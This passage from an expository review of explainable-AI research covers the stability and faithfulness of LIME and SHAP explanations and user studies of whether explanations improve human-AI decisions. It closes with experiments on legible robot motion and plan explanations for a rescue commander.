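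*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests fixing the random seed or using a deterministic sampling procedure. With a fixed seed, the applicant would get the same list every time, even if another seed would have given her a different one. A stable explanation can still be wrong, since a program that always answered "income" would be perfectly stable, though Zhou and colleagues call stability the most important property of an explanation method. Taking more samples also can't fix the errors that Garreau and von Luxburg found in the limit of many samples, such as a zero weight for an important feature.

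### Explaining a model whose rule is known

To check whether an explanation is right, researchers can write the model themselves. Zhou and colleagues used

$$f(x)=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.05)^2+5.2x_4+5x_5$$

at the point (0.51, 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The slopes there are 18 for $x_3$, about 11.3 for $x_2$, 10.9 for $x_1$, 5.2 for $x_4$ and 5 for $x_5$. LIME's lists varied from run to run where two slopes were close, with an index of 0.82 for the top two features and 0.79 for the top four. S-LIME had an index of 1 throughout. However, these figures again measure agreement between runs and not agreement with the slopes. The paper gives the expected order as $x_3$, $x_1$, $x_2$, although the slope for $x_2$ is slightly larger than that for $x_1$.

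A single formula also tests only one kind of behaviour. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) uses a harder design, in which a decision tree divides data with eight features into regions and each region has its own linear rule. The right explanation changes from region to region, so the test detects a surrogate that averages over several of them. Even so, doing well on an artificial rule is weak evidence about a network trained on real data. The known answer also has to be the quantity the method is meant to estimate. A method that compares an applicant with the average, for example, shouldn't be marked down for failing to return slopes.

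For a real model, researchers can still compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs. Shrestha and colleagues did this with 50,000 samples around each input. The table gives the average error for a neural network trained on credit data, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Kernel width | LIME | Surrogate made of joined line segments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.258 | 0.140 |
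| 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.234 |
| 2.9 (LIME's default here) | 0.650 | 0.308 |
| 4.0 | 0.876 | 0.330 |

The network outputs probabilities, so a surrogate that always answered 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5. LIME's error is above 0.5 at its default width, probably in part because Shrestha and colleagues drew the test samples the way their own method does. But those samples are the applicant's neighbours, which a local explanation is supposed to describe.

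The small errors at narrow widths are weak evidence of a good surrogate, because the model's output hardly changes over such a short distance and a constant would also have a small error. Researchers therefore often use $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. A constant equal to the average output has an $R^2$ of 0. On images, *GLIME* found an $R^2$ close to 0 for LIME at widths of 0.25 and 0.5.

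A high $R^2$ can mislead too. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene replaced LIME's linear surrogate with decision trees to explain programs that detect attacks on computer networks. $R^2$ was close to 1 with some sampling methods. But a deep enough tree can memorise the samples it was fitted to, so a high $R^2$ means little unless it is measured on new samples. Three of the four detection programs were also made of trees, so a tree could probably imitate them easily.

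### Deleting the features said to matter

If an explanation gives income the largest weight, removing income should change the output more than removing any other feature. To test this, researchers delete features in order of weight and record how fast the output falls. They may also keep only the top features and check whether the output stays the same. They can run both tests without knowing the model's rule.

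But the tester, like SHAP, has to replace the deleted feature with something, and this can create an applicant unlike any in the training data. Suppose that in the bank's data everyone with a mortgage owns a home, and the tester changes "owns a home" to "no" but leaves the mortgage in place. If the applicant's score drops sharply, the model may rely on home ownership, or it may produce odd scores for impossible applicants. The test can then rank an explanation that correctly describes how the model treats real applicants below one that happens to predict its scores for impossible ones.

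Images have the same problem. According to *GLIME*, the samples that LIME creates from photographs are typically about 70% as far from the original as a completely black image. The replacement also favours some features over others. If the tester blacks out patches, for instance, a patch that was already black will seem not to matter. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) concludes that tests of this kind are severely limited as measures of faithfulness.

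LIME and SHAP also have an advantage in these tests because they fit their weights to the model's responses to missing features. A good result shows that they predict such responses well, which is close to what they were built to do.

Some researchers instead remove the features from the training data and train a new model, a procedure called Remove and Retrain. Inputs without those features then resemble the data the model was trained on. But the new model isn't the one that refused the applicant. If income and job title carry the same information, the new model can use job title and perform as well as the old one, even though the old one relied entirely on income.

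### Comparing methods on the same prediction

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the sizes of the weights were not comparable across methods.

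The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Suppose one method ranks the applicant's debts first, her income second and her missed payment third, all counting against her. Another ranks her debts first and her missed payment second, both against her, and her income third, in her favour.

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top features that are on both lists | 1 |
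| Rank agreement | share that are also in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | share that are on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation for a chosen set of features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

They applied the measures to LIME, SHAP and four methods based on gradients. The methods ran to convergence or with far more samples than usual, so random sampling can't explain most of the disagreement. On COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked higher, but the data had only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and random lists would have an average agreement of 0.71. Disagreement was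 generally stronger on a set of German loan applications with 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where rank agreement was mostly below 0.1.

For photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored patches or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP both scored patches, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored each pixel separately, had a correlation of 0.001. Some of this difference must come from the number of features, since there are far more ways to rank thousands of pixels than a few dozen patches.

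Two methods can disagree and both be right if they measure different quantities. For example, Krishna and colleagues found strong disagreement between the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the feature's value. Methods can agree because they share an error, such as filling in missing features with the same unrealistic values. A developer can also build a model so that explanations based on altered inputs are misleading.

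*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This might make the models easier to explain, but because the agreement would result from training, it could not be independent evidence that the explanations are faithful.

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers about how they resolve such conflicts, participants either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

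### What the variants of LIME repair

Knab and colleagues sort LIME's faults into five kinds. The samples may not represent the input's neighbourhood, the surrogate may fit badly, the explanation may be hard to read, it may change between runs, and it may take too long. They list 48 variants that address one or more of these faults. Twenty target instability and only three target computing time, which fits their observation that repairing one fault often worsens another. These are some examples:

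| Variant | Fault | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | instability | adds samples until the choice of features settles | up to 100 times as many model calls in the sepsis test |
| DLIME | instability | uses training examples near the input instead of random samples | needs the training data |
| BayLIME | instability, poor fit | combines the samples with prior knowledge | someone has to supply the prior knowledge |
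| ALIME | instability, poor fit | trains a second network to create and weight the samples | extra training |
| LIMEtree | poor fit | replaces the linear surrogate with a decision tree | no longer gives one weight per feature |
| Attention-LIME | computing time | uses the model's attention weights to choose samples | needs access to the model's internals |

DLIME gives the same explanation every time it is run on the same case, but *OptiLIME* (2020) points out that it may approximate the model badly in regions with few training examples. An unusual applicant would then get a stable but inaccurate explanation. OptiLIME looks for a kernel width that balances stability against fit. Other variants group features differently. DSEG-LIME, for instance, uses an image model to divide a photograph into objects and their parts, so that readers can recognize the patches.

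It is hard to tell which variant is best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of them, and many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME. Papers that include another variant usually choose S-LIME or BayLIME, because the code for those two is available. Researchers also use different measures, often ones that suit the improvement they claim. A bank that wants to use a variant would have to compare them on its own model.

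### Surrogates for language models

A text can be divided into features in many ways, but LIME normally deletes single words or tokens. *LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that this often destroys the meaning the surrogate is supposed to explain. For example, deleting "not" from "not a bad film" reverses the judgement, and deleting "bad" leaves the unnatural phrase "not a film". The paper instead uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text, and reports more stable explanations than with random deletion. However, the explanation then depends partly on what the second model writes.

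*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to delete whole sentences. The remaining text stays grammatical, but the explanation can't show which word in a sentence mattered. The features can also be facts in a prompt, such as the symptoms of a hypothetical patient in *llmSHAP* (2025).

The output may also be text, but a surrogate can only be fitted to numbers. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) therefore converts each new output into a number, such as its similarity to the original output. The method starts with large pieces of the input and divides them into smaller ones, which keeps the number of model calls roughly proportional to the number of features.

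That number matters because each call to a large model takes time and money. Computing exact Shapley values for a text of 20 sentences takes more than a million calls, one for each combination of sentences. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) estimates Shapley values for four language models that classify financial records. For loans with 21 features, the program goes through four random feature orders with 22 steps each and fills in missing values in five ways at each step, so each applicant takes 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls. Explaining 1,000 loan decisions would take 440,000 calls, compared with 1,000 to make them. The regression version of SHAP would need about 2,200 calls per applicant.

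*ProxySPEX* (2025) looks for groups of words that jointly affect a model's output. For $n$ features, it uses between 2 and 8 times $n\log_2 n$ model calls, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for a text with 100 features. To test it, the researchers hid random parts of each text 1,000 times and measured how well the explanation predicted the model's output. As the number of calls grew, a linear surrogate stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to improve. More samples therefore can't make up for a surrogate that leaves out interactions. An earlier version, *SPEX* (2025), defines faithfulness as the $R^2$ on such masked texts, so a high score doesn't show how well the explanation describes the model's behaviour on normal texts.

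*llmSHAP* compares several shortcuts that need less computation with the full Shapley calculation, and finds that removing one feature at a time gives results that vary notably with the number of features. The comparison shows how close a shortcut comes to the Shapley values, but it doesn't test whether those values describe the model well.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) ran word-deletion tests on a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, using 100 inputs. LIME, SHAP and a version of SHAP that uses log-odds instead of probabilities all did better than the method of removing one word at a time. We should expect this when words are redundant, since removing either of two words that support the answer equally may change nothing, while removing both changes the answer. No method was best on every measure. In one comparison, removing LIME's top words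 lowered the model's probability by 0.455 on average, the most of any method. But when the researchers removed words one after another and averaged the probability along the way, the log-odds version had the lowest average, at 0.180, compared with 0.194 for LIME and 0.211 for ordinary SHAP.

When a model writes out its reasoning, a sentence in the prompt may affect the answer only through an intermediate step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through these steps. On two sets of questions, its method outperformed the usual direct scores in all 40 sentence-deletion comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%. Deleting whole sentences leaves the input less broken than deleting words, but a mathematics problem missing a sentence may have no answer.

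*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) measures how well its scores single out the relevant words, which is different from faithfulness. The results for three older models were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also suggests using such scores as a sign of how reliable a model is, because a related measure had a correlation of 0.80 with the models' factual accuracy. With only three models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

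## Experiments with people who see feature weights or training examples

Even an explanation that matches the model may not help the person who reads it. Suppose a loan officer at the bank sees the model's recommendation and a list of feature weights. The list may help her predict the model's output for the next applicant, or notice when the model is wrong. She and the model may then decide more cases correctly together than either would alone. Or the list may only make her trust the model more, which helps only if the model is reliable enough to justify that trust.

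Researchers have measured all four outcomes, and success on one is a poor predictor of success on the others. A loan officer who knows exactly how the model weighs income can predict its outputs and still accept its decision when it wrongly refuses a loan. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, notes that most studies recruit crowd workers. These people do small paid tasks online, and few of them have ever decided on a loan.

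### Discovering that a classifier is bad

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people in the paper that introduced LIME. For the best known one, they trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

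The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but the classifier had labelled a wolf that was not in snow as a husky, and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with the patches that LIME had picked out, and answered the questions again.

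| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that people with some training can use feature weights to spot a simple, visible flaw. But no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so part of the change may come from the second look. Everyone also saw a bad classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would have lowered trust in a good one too. And the students judged the classifier as a whole, rather than deciding whether a particular prediction was right, as a loan officer must.

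The other two experiments used crowd workers and the classifier that separates Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. In one, participants chose between the original classifier and a version trained on cleaned data. The original was more accurate on the newsgroup test posts (94.0% versus 88.6%), but the cleaned version was more accurate on pages from religious and atheist websites (69.0% versus 57.3%), so test accuracy alone would have pointed to the wrong classifier. Participants saw explanations of up to six words for each of six posts, and they generally picked the cleaned version. They did better when a program selected posts that covered many important words than when the posts were random. A cruder method, which removes words until the prediction flips, also worked well, so the benefit isn't specific to LIME.

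In the last experiment, ten people marked words that the original classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it for each of them. Two more rounds with new participants produced 250 classifiers. The work took less than 11 minutes per classifier, and accuracy on the websites rose. The participants could improve the model because they knew which words have nothing to do with religion. A loan officer may not know whether a weight of −0.2 on a postcode is a mistake.

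### Predicting the model's output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000.

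In the first test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the second test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the model's output for a changed version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. In both tests the model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants couldn't succeed just by working out the right answer.

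They compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, a prototype (a known case that the model treats as most similar to the input), a series of small edits that would flip the output, and a combination of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns split the 2,166 responses by data set, and the last two split them by test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Changed inputs |
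|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Edits that flip the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant, the one for LIME on income records and the one for prototypes on changed inputs. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The estimates are also imprecise because only about four people tested each method on each data set. The gain for LIME on income records could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points.

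LIME's explanation failed for one film review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model had classified as positive. LIME listed five words with weights below 0.04, while the surrogate's constant term was 0.91. When the researchers replaced three of those words, the output changed to negative, which nobody could have predicted from such small weights.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. LIME and the combination got the highest ratings on both data sets, but the researchers detected no link between higher ratings and better predictions. On the reviews, each extra point was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. So a bank can't find out which explanation helps its staff by asking them which one they like.

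### Seeing the whole model

LIME's weights may be inaccurate, so people might do better with an explanation that is certain to match the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with a model simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, or only its output. For ordinary flats, the outputs were the same in every condition, so only the presentation differed.

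The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that saw no model. For each flat, the other participants guessed the model's output, then saw it and estimated the price themselves. As expected, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its output best. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it would have made their estimates for ordinary flats more accurate, because the model did better on those flats than the people who adjusted its estimates.

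The last two flats were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model's price for it was far too high. All the groups with a model gave higher estimates than the group without one, and those who saw the coefficients corrected the model less than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. The other flat, with two bathrooms, was less odd, and the groups deviated from the model's price for it about equally.

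The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the flat itself. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates before seeing any model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than before. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual flats to some participants, and the difference between clear and black-box models almost disappeared. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst in several respects, such as guessing the model's output, which also suggests that they had too much to read.

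These results are relevant to Rudin's case for interpretable models. Lay users can predict a readable model's output more easily, but readability alone doesn't make them notice when the output is absurd. But participants received a flat payment in every experiment, so they had little reason to study the coefficients carefully. A loan officer who is responsible for her decisions might do better.

### Deciding together with the AI

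Many early experiments reported that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight of them and found that in all eight the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone reached 87%. When the AI is that much better, people become more accurate by following it blindly, so a gain in accuracy can come from over-reliance.

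Bansal and colleagues (a different Bansal) therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who each judged 50 beer reviews, judged 50 book reviews or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, but on the reviews they couldn't get it by always following the AI. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was often a set of words highlighted by LIME.

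On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%. No explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing just the answer and confidence, on any task. This was also true of explanations chosen by one of the researchers instead of LIME, so poor explanations can't be the whole reason for the lack of improvement.

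The average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose people accept 95% of the AI's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If the AI is right 84% of the time and each question has two possible answers, people are right in 87.8% of cases. If an explanation raises the acceptance rates to 97% and 60%, they are right in 87.9%. Total accuracy barely changes, although people accept more of the AI's mistakes.

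The researchers tried to prevent this by showing arguments for the two most likely answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final decisions were no better. Someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. The results on the law questions are also limited because the researchers wrote or adapted the explanations themselves, including plausible arguments for wrong answers. This part therefore tested how people respond to a persuasive argument rather than to a description of the model.

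Here too, satisfaction and accuracy didn't rise together. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the researchers' adaptive explanations found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group wasn't significantly more accurate.

### Training examples compared with feature weights

Experiments that show people training examples are much rarer. *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) compared training examples directly with highlighted words. Participants played Quizbowl, a trivia game in which a question appears word by word, with difficult clues first. A player may interrupt at any time to answer, but loses points for a wrong answer. The computer suggested answers by finding the most similar text in its training data, either a Wikipedia page or an old question, and using that text's label.

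The system could show its ten best guesses with scores, highlight the important words in the question, and show passages from the training texts that supported its top guess. The researchers randomly switched each display on or off, using all eight combinations. They excluded people who had answered very few questions, which left 30 experts who had answered 1,983 questions and 30 crowd workers who had answered 600.

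Training examples helped the novices most, while highlighted words helped the experts most. Seeing both together helped experts further but not novices, perhaps because novices had too much to take in. For one question, some experts saw a passage saying that Thoreau had refused to pay a poll tax because he opposed the Mexican-American War. Three of them gave the right answer, "Civil Disobedience", before half of the question had appeared. No expert without the passage answered correctly before 72% of the question had appeared.

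The novices trusted the computer too much. With its help they interrupted about as early as the experts, but they were less accurate and worse at rejecting bad suggestions. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the experts played against each other while the novices played alone. The two kinds of explanation were also not independent, because the highlighted words came from the match with the training text.

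The other evidence is limited. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites two experiments on explanations that use examples. In one, when the AI was right, people who saw examples predicted incomes more accurately than people without AI help. In the other, on stock trading, a confident but wrong AI misled people more often when its explanations used examples than when they used features or rules. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, prototypes helped with changed inputs and LIME helped with income records, but the prototypes came from a separate model built to use them, so that comparison is also confounded.

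None of these experiments tests influence scores. Feng and Boyd-Graber's system took its answers from the texts it showed, and those texts contained facts that players could use. The examples that influence scores rank highest often lack such facts, and we still know little about whether people can do anything useful with them.

### Pooled results

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. All measured how often people chose the right answer, so the results concern decisions people make with AI support rather than how well they predict the model. Haag expressed each effect in standard deviations of people's accuracy.

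| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone as adviser | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The first row mostly shows that AI advice helps. The second shows how much the explanation adds to that advice, which is very little. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is less than one point. Someone who sees explanations would do better than someone who sees only the AI's answer about 52 or 53 times in 100.

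Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated how likely each experiment's design was to bias its result, for instance through unclear random assignment. The effect of explanations was 0.05 in experiments with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall effect was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. He found no significant difference between feature weights, examples and explanations that show what would have to change for the AI to decide differently. That doesn't prove they are equally useful, because each may suit some tasks better than others.

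The Living Library summarises a larger meta-analysis of 106 experiments with people and AI, with or without explanations. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks.

A single large experiment can still find a benefit from explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 crowd workers classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with the AI's prediction, or with its prediction and an explanation. The researchers report that explanations improved performance, but with so many participants, even a small effect can be statistically significant.

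Results among clinicians are mixed. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. Of ten studies on attitudes such as trust, four found an increase, three a decrease and three no effect. Some of the decreases were appropriate because they occurred when the AI explained wrong advice.

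### When an explanation helps

If the AI is much more accurate than the person, or the reverse, the weaker one has little to add. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) reviewed 44 articles on experts who used AI advice and concluded that the expert and the AI do best together when both perform at similarly high levels. Even then, they must make different mistakes. Bansal and colleagues found the smallest gain on book reviews, where the AI was right on few of the reviews that people struggled with.

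The difficulty of a task also affects over-reliance. Most of the AI's mistakes on those book reviews were easy for people to see, and explaining the AI's answer made participants about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, the reverse of what happened with beer reviews and law questions. The researchers suggest that participants had seen the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

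Expertise helps for a similar reason, since the Quizbowl experts knew enough to reject bad suggestions. It also affects how much information a person can use at once. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that covers 20 papers on explanations, cites some studies in which explanations, particularly several at once, increased mental effort or slowed people down, and others in which they raised trust.

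Explanations seem most useful when they let people check the AI's answer. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* argues that the benefit depends largely on whether people can do this, and that explanations can otherwise make them more confident without making them more accurate. Many of the experiments fit this. A student can see that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, and a Quizbowl player can compare the passage about Thoreau with the question. A coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom accurately describes the model, but people can't tell from it what a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms would sell for.

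Loan decisions are hard to check in this way. If the explanation gives a large weight to a missed payment, the officer can look up whether the applicant missed it, but she can't find out from the record or the weight whether the applicant will repay. An explanation could therefore help her catch wrong records without helping her judge whether the model is right about an applicant whose records are correct.

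## Experiments with people who watch or check plans

It may take years to learn whether an applicant repays a loan, but anyone watching the delivery robot soon sees where it was going. Experimenters can therefore measure how soon and how accurately people guess a robot's goal, and whether they finish a shared task faster. The early studies of explicable plans instead asked people whether the robot's actions made sense to them. These ratings measure explicability directly, but they don't measure whether people work faster or more safely beside the robot.

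### Rating explicable plans

Zhang and colleagues filmed a robot building towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked just like the light ones, so a person watching couldn't tell why the robot avoided them. In one scene, the robot's optimal plan was to put two light blocks on top of a heavy one. The plan that people expected took fewer actions but required the robot to lift the heavy block.

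Thirteen people recruited on a campus watched videos of both kinds of plan for eight problems. They marked each action as part of building the tower or as having no purpose they could see, then scored the whole plan from 1 to 10. They saw a purpose in 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% of those in the optimal plans. The average score was 9.65 for the explicable plans and 6.92 for the optimal ones.

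These differences are large for so few people, but the researchers had picked test problems in which the optimal plan was likely to look odd. In 19 of the 23 training problems, the optimal plan was already the most explicable one, so the average benefit in everyday work would probably be smaller. The researchers also hoped that explicable plans would help factory workers concentrate on their own tasks, but the experiment couldn't test this because the participants had no other task.

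Kulkarni and colleagues ran similar tests with a simulated car and a delivery robot. For the car, 20 licensed drivers labelled the actions in 40 plans, which gave the program 159 scored examples to learn from. Ten people then judged new plans for 13 problems, and the explicable plan got a higher average score than the optimal one in every problem. For the delivery robot, nine people judged plans for eight problems from pictures of the robot at successive stages, and they also gave the explicable plans higher scores. In the car tests, the planner had a generous limit on how much worse than optimal a plan could be, so we don't know how much of the improvement would remain under a stricter limit.

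The lowest-scoring delivery plans had the robot stack cups on electronic devices. People may have rated these plans low more out of disapproval than surprise. A person can understand that stacking a cup on a device saves a trip and still object to it. The observer's model gave risky actions a higher cost because they might damage the items, so it was arguably better than the robot's model. After ratings like these, an engineer should consider correcting the robot's action costs before treating the objection as a misunderstanding.

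In both papers, people judged the test plans by the same method used to label the training plans. The results therefore show that a planner can learn what people will mark as sensible and apply it to new problems of the same kind. No participant had to predict the robot's next action or work near it.

### Making tea with a robot

In 2013, Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the predictability and legibility of a robot's motion can conflict, but the viewers watched online videos and weren't working with the robot.

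Two years later, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. Only five of them had a technical background. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant collected the ingredients for that colour. Participants could start sooner if they could tell earlier which cup the robot was reaching for.

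Each participant worked with functional, predictable and legible robot motion, in a sequence that varied between participants. The functional motion came from a standard planner that only has to reach the goal without hitting anything, and the other two were as defined earlier. All three motions took the same amount of time. The researchers took their main measurements on an order in which the cups stood close together and far from the robot, which made a direct reach ambiguous for much of the way.

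| Measure | Legible compared with predictable | Predictable compared with functional |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the participant knew the cup | 33% shorter | shorter |
| Total time for the order | no significant difference | shorter |
| Ratings of fluency, trust, safety and so on | no significant difference | higher |
| Final choice of the fastest, easiest and preferred motion | higher | no significant difference |

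The first row is the best evidence that legible motion helps, because it measures what people did and 17 of the 18 were faster with legible motion. Fifteen also finished the order sooner, but the average gain was not statistically significant. Some participants recognised the cup early but lost part of the time they had saved by looking back at the robot to make sure. When the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage even on the first measure.

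The functional motion did worse here than it usually would, because the researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible one. Even so, one participant identified the cup almost immediately with this motion, because he had noticed that the robot took the cups in the same order in each round. An office robot that makes the same trip every morning may likewise not need legible motion, because people already know where it is going.

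The planner also assumes that the observer sees everything the robot does. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa object in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that people watch from a particular place, which biases how they perceive the motion. For example, a bend in the arm towards the viewer may be hard to see.

The tea experiment measured safety only through participants' ratings. Participants felt equally safe with legible and predictable motion, and they were surprisingly willing to work while the robot used functional motion. The researchers suspect that being in a laboratory made participants trust the robot too much.

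### What people say they expected

Participants tended to rate the legible motion as both more legible and more predictable, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.91. Dragan and colleagues had expected participants to find the legible motion more legible but the predictable motion more predictable. Some participants described the legible motion as direct or efficient, and some wrongly said that the predictable motion had started towards the wrong cup.

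The researchers' explanation is that people had an easier time with the legible motion and concluded that it must be what they had expected. To test this, they asked 16 people online to imagine how the robot would move and then choose between videos of the two motions. These participants didn't have to work out which cup was the robot's goal. They chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time, which the researchers report as significantly more than half. Sixteen people making one choice each would be too few for a significant result, so each person presumably chose more than once, which makes the evidence weaker than if each choice had come from a different person.

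If the explanation is right, it is also a problem for the ratings of explicable plans, because someone who says a plan matched her expectations may mean only that she found it easy to deal with. It would be safer to ask people what they expect before they see the plan, as in the online follow-up.

People also invented reasons for the functional motion, which the planner had produced by trying random arm positions until it found a path without collisions. They said the robot was searching before it chose a cup, that it was playing with them, or that it had tricked them. A couple of participants rated this motion the most intelligent of the three.

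### Explaining a detour to a rescue commander

The experiments on model reconciliation appeared in 2018 and 2019 under the same title as the theoretical paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They use a mock rescue in which a robot inside a damaged building has an accurate map, while its commander outside has an old one. Rubble now blocks some passages shown on the old map, and collapsed walls have opened new ones.

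In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot. Each person saw 12 plans, each with both maps, and marked changes on the commander's map to convince him that the plan would work and was the best available. Twelve people could mark as much as they liked, and mostly listed every difference between the maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and mostly gave the smallest set of changes that made the plan optimal. The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being told to, but the first group mostly included them.

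The instructions asked participants to mark up a map, so we can't conclude that people naturally explain plans by correcting a listener's model. Most agreed that the corrections were necessary, but fewer thought they were enough, and many added written comments. Some compared the plan's cost with that of alternatives, or addressed only the routes the commander was likely to have in mind. Others left out facts he would discover anyway when he saw the robot pass through.

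In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander in a game with 12 maps. They had to decide whether each plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could also skip a map. The researchers warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although there were no impossible plans.

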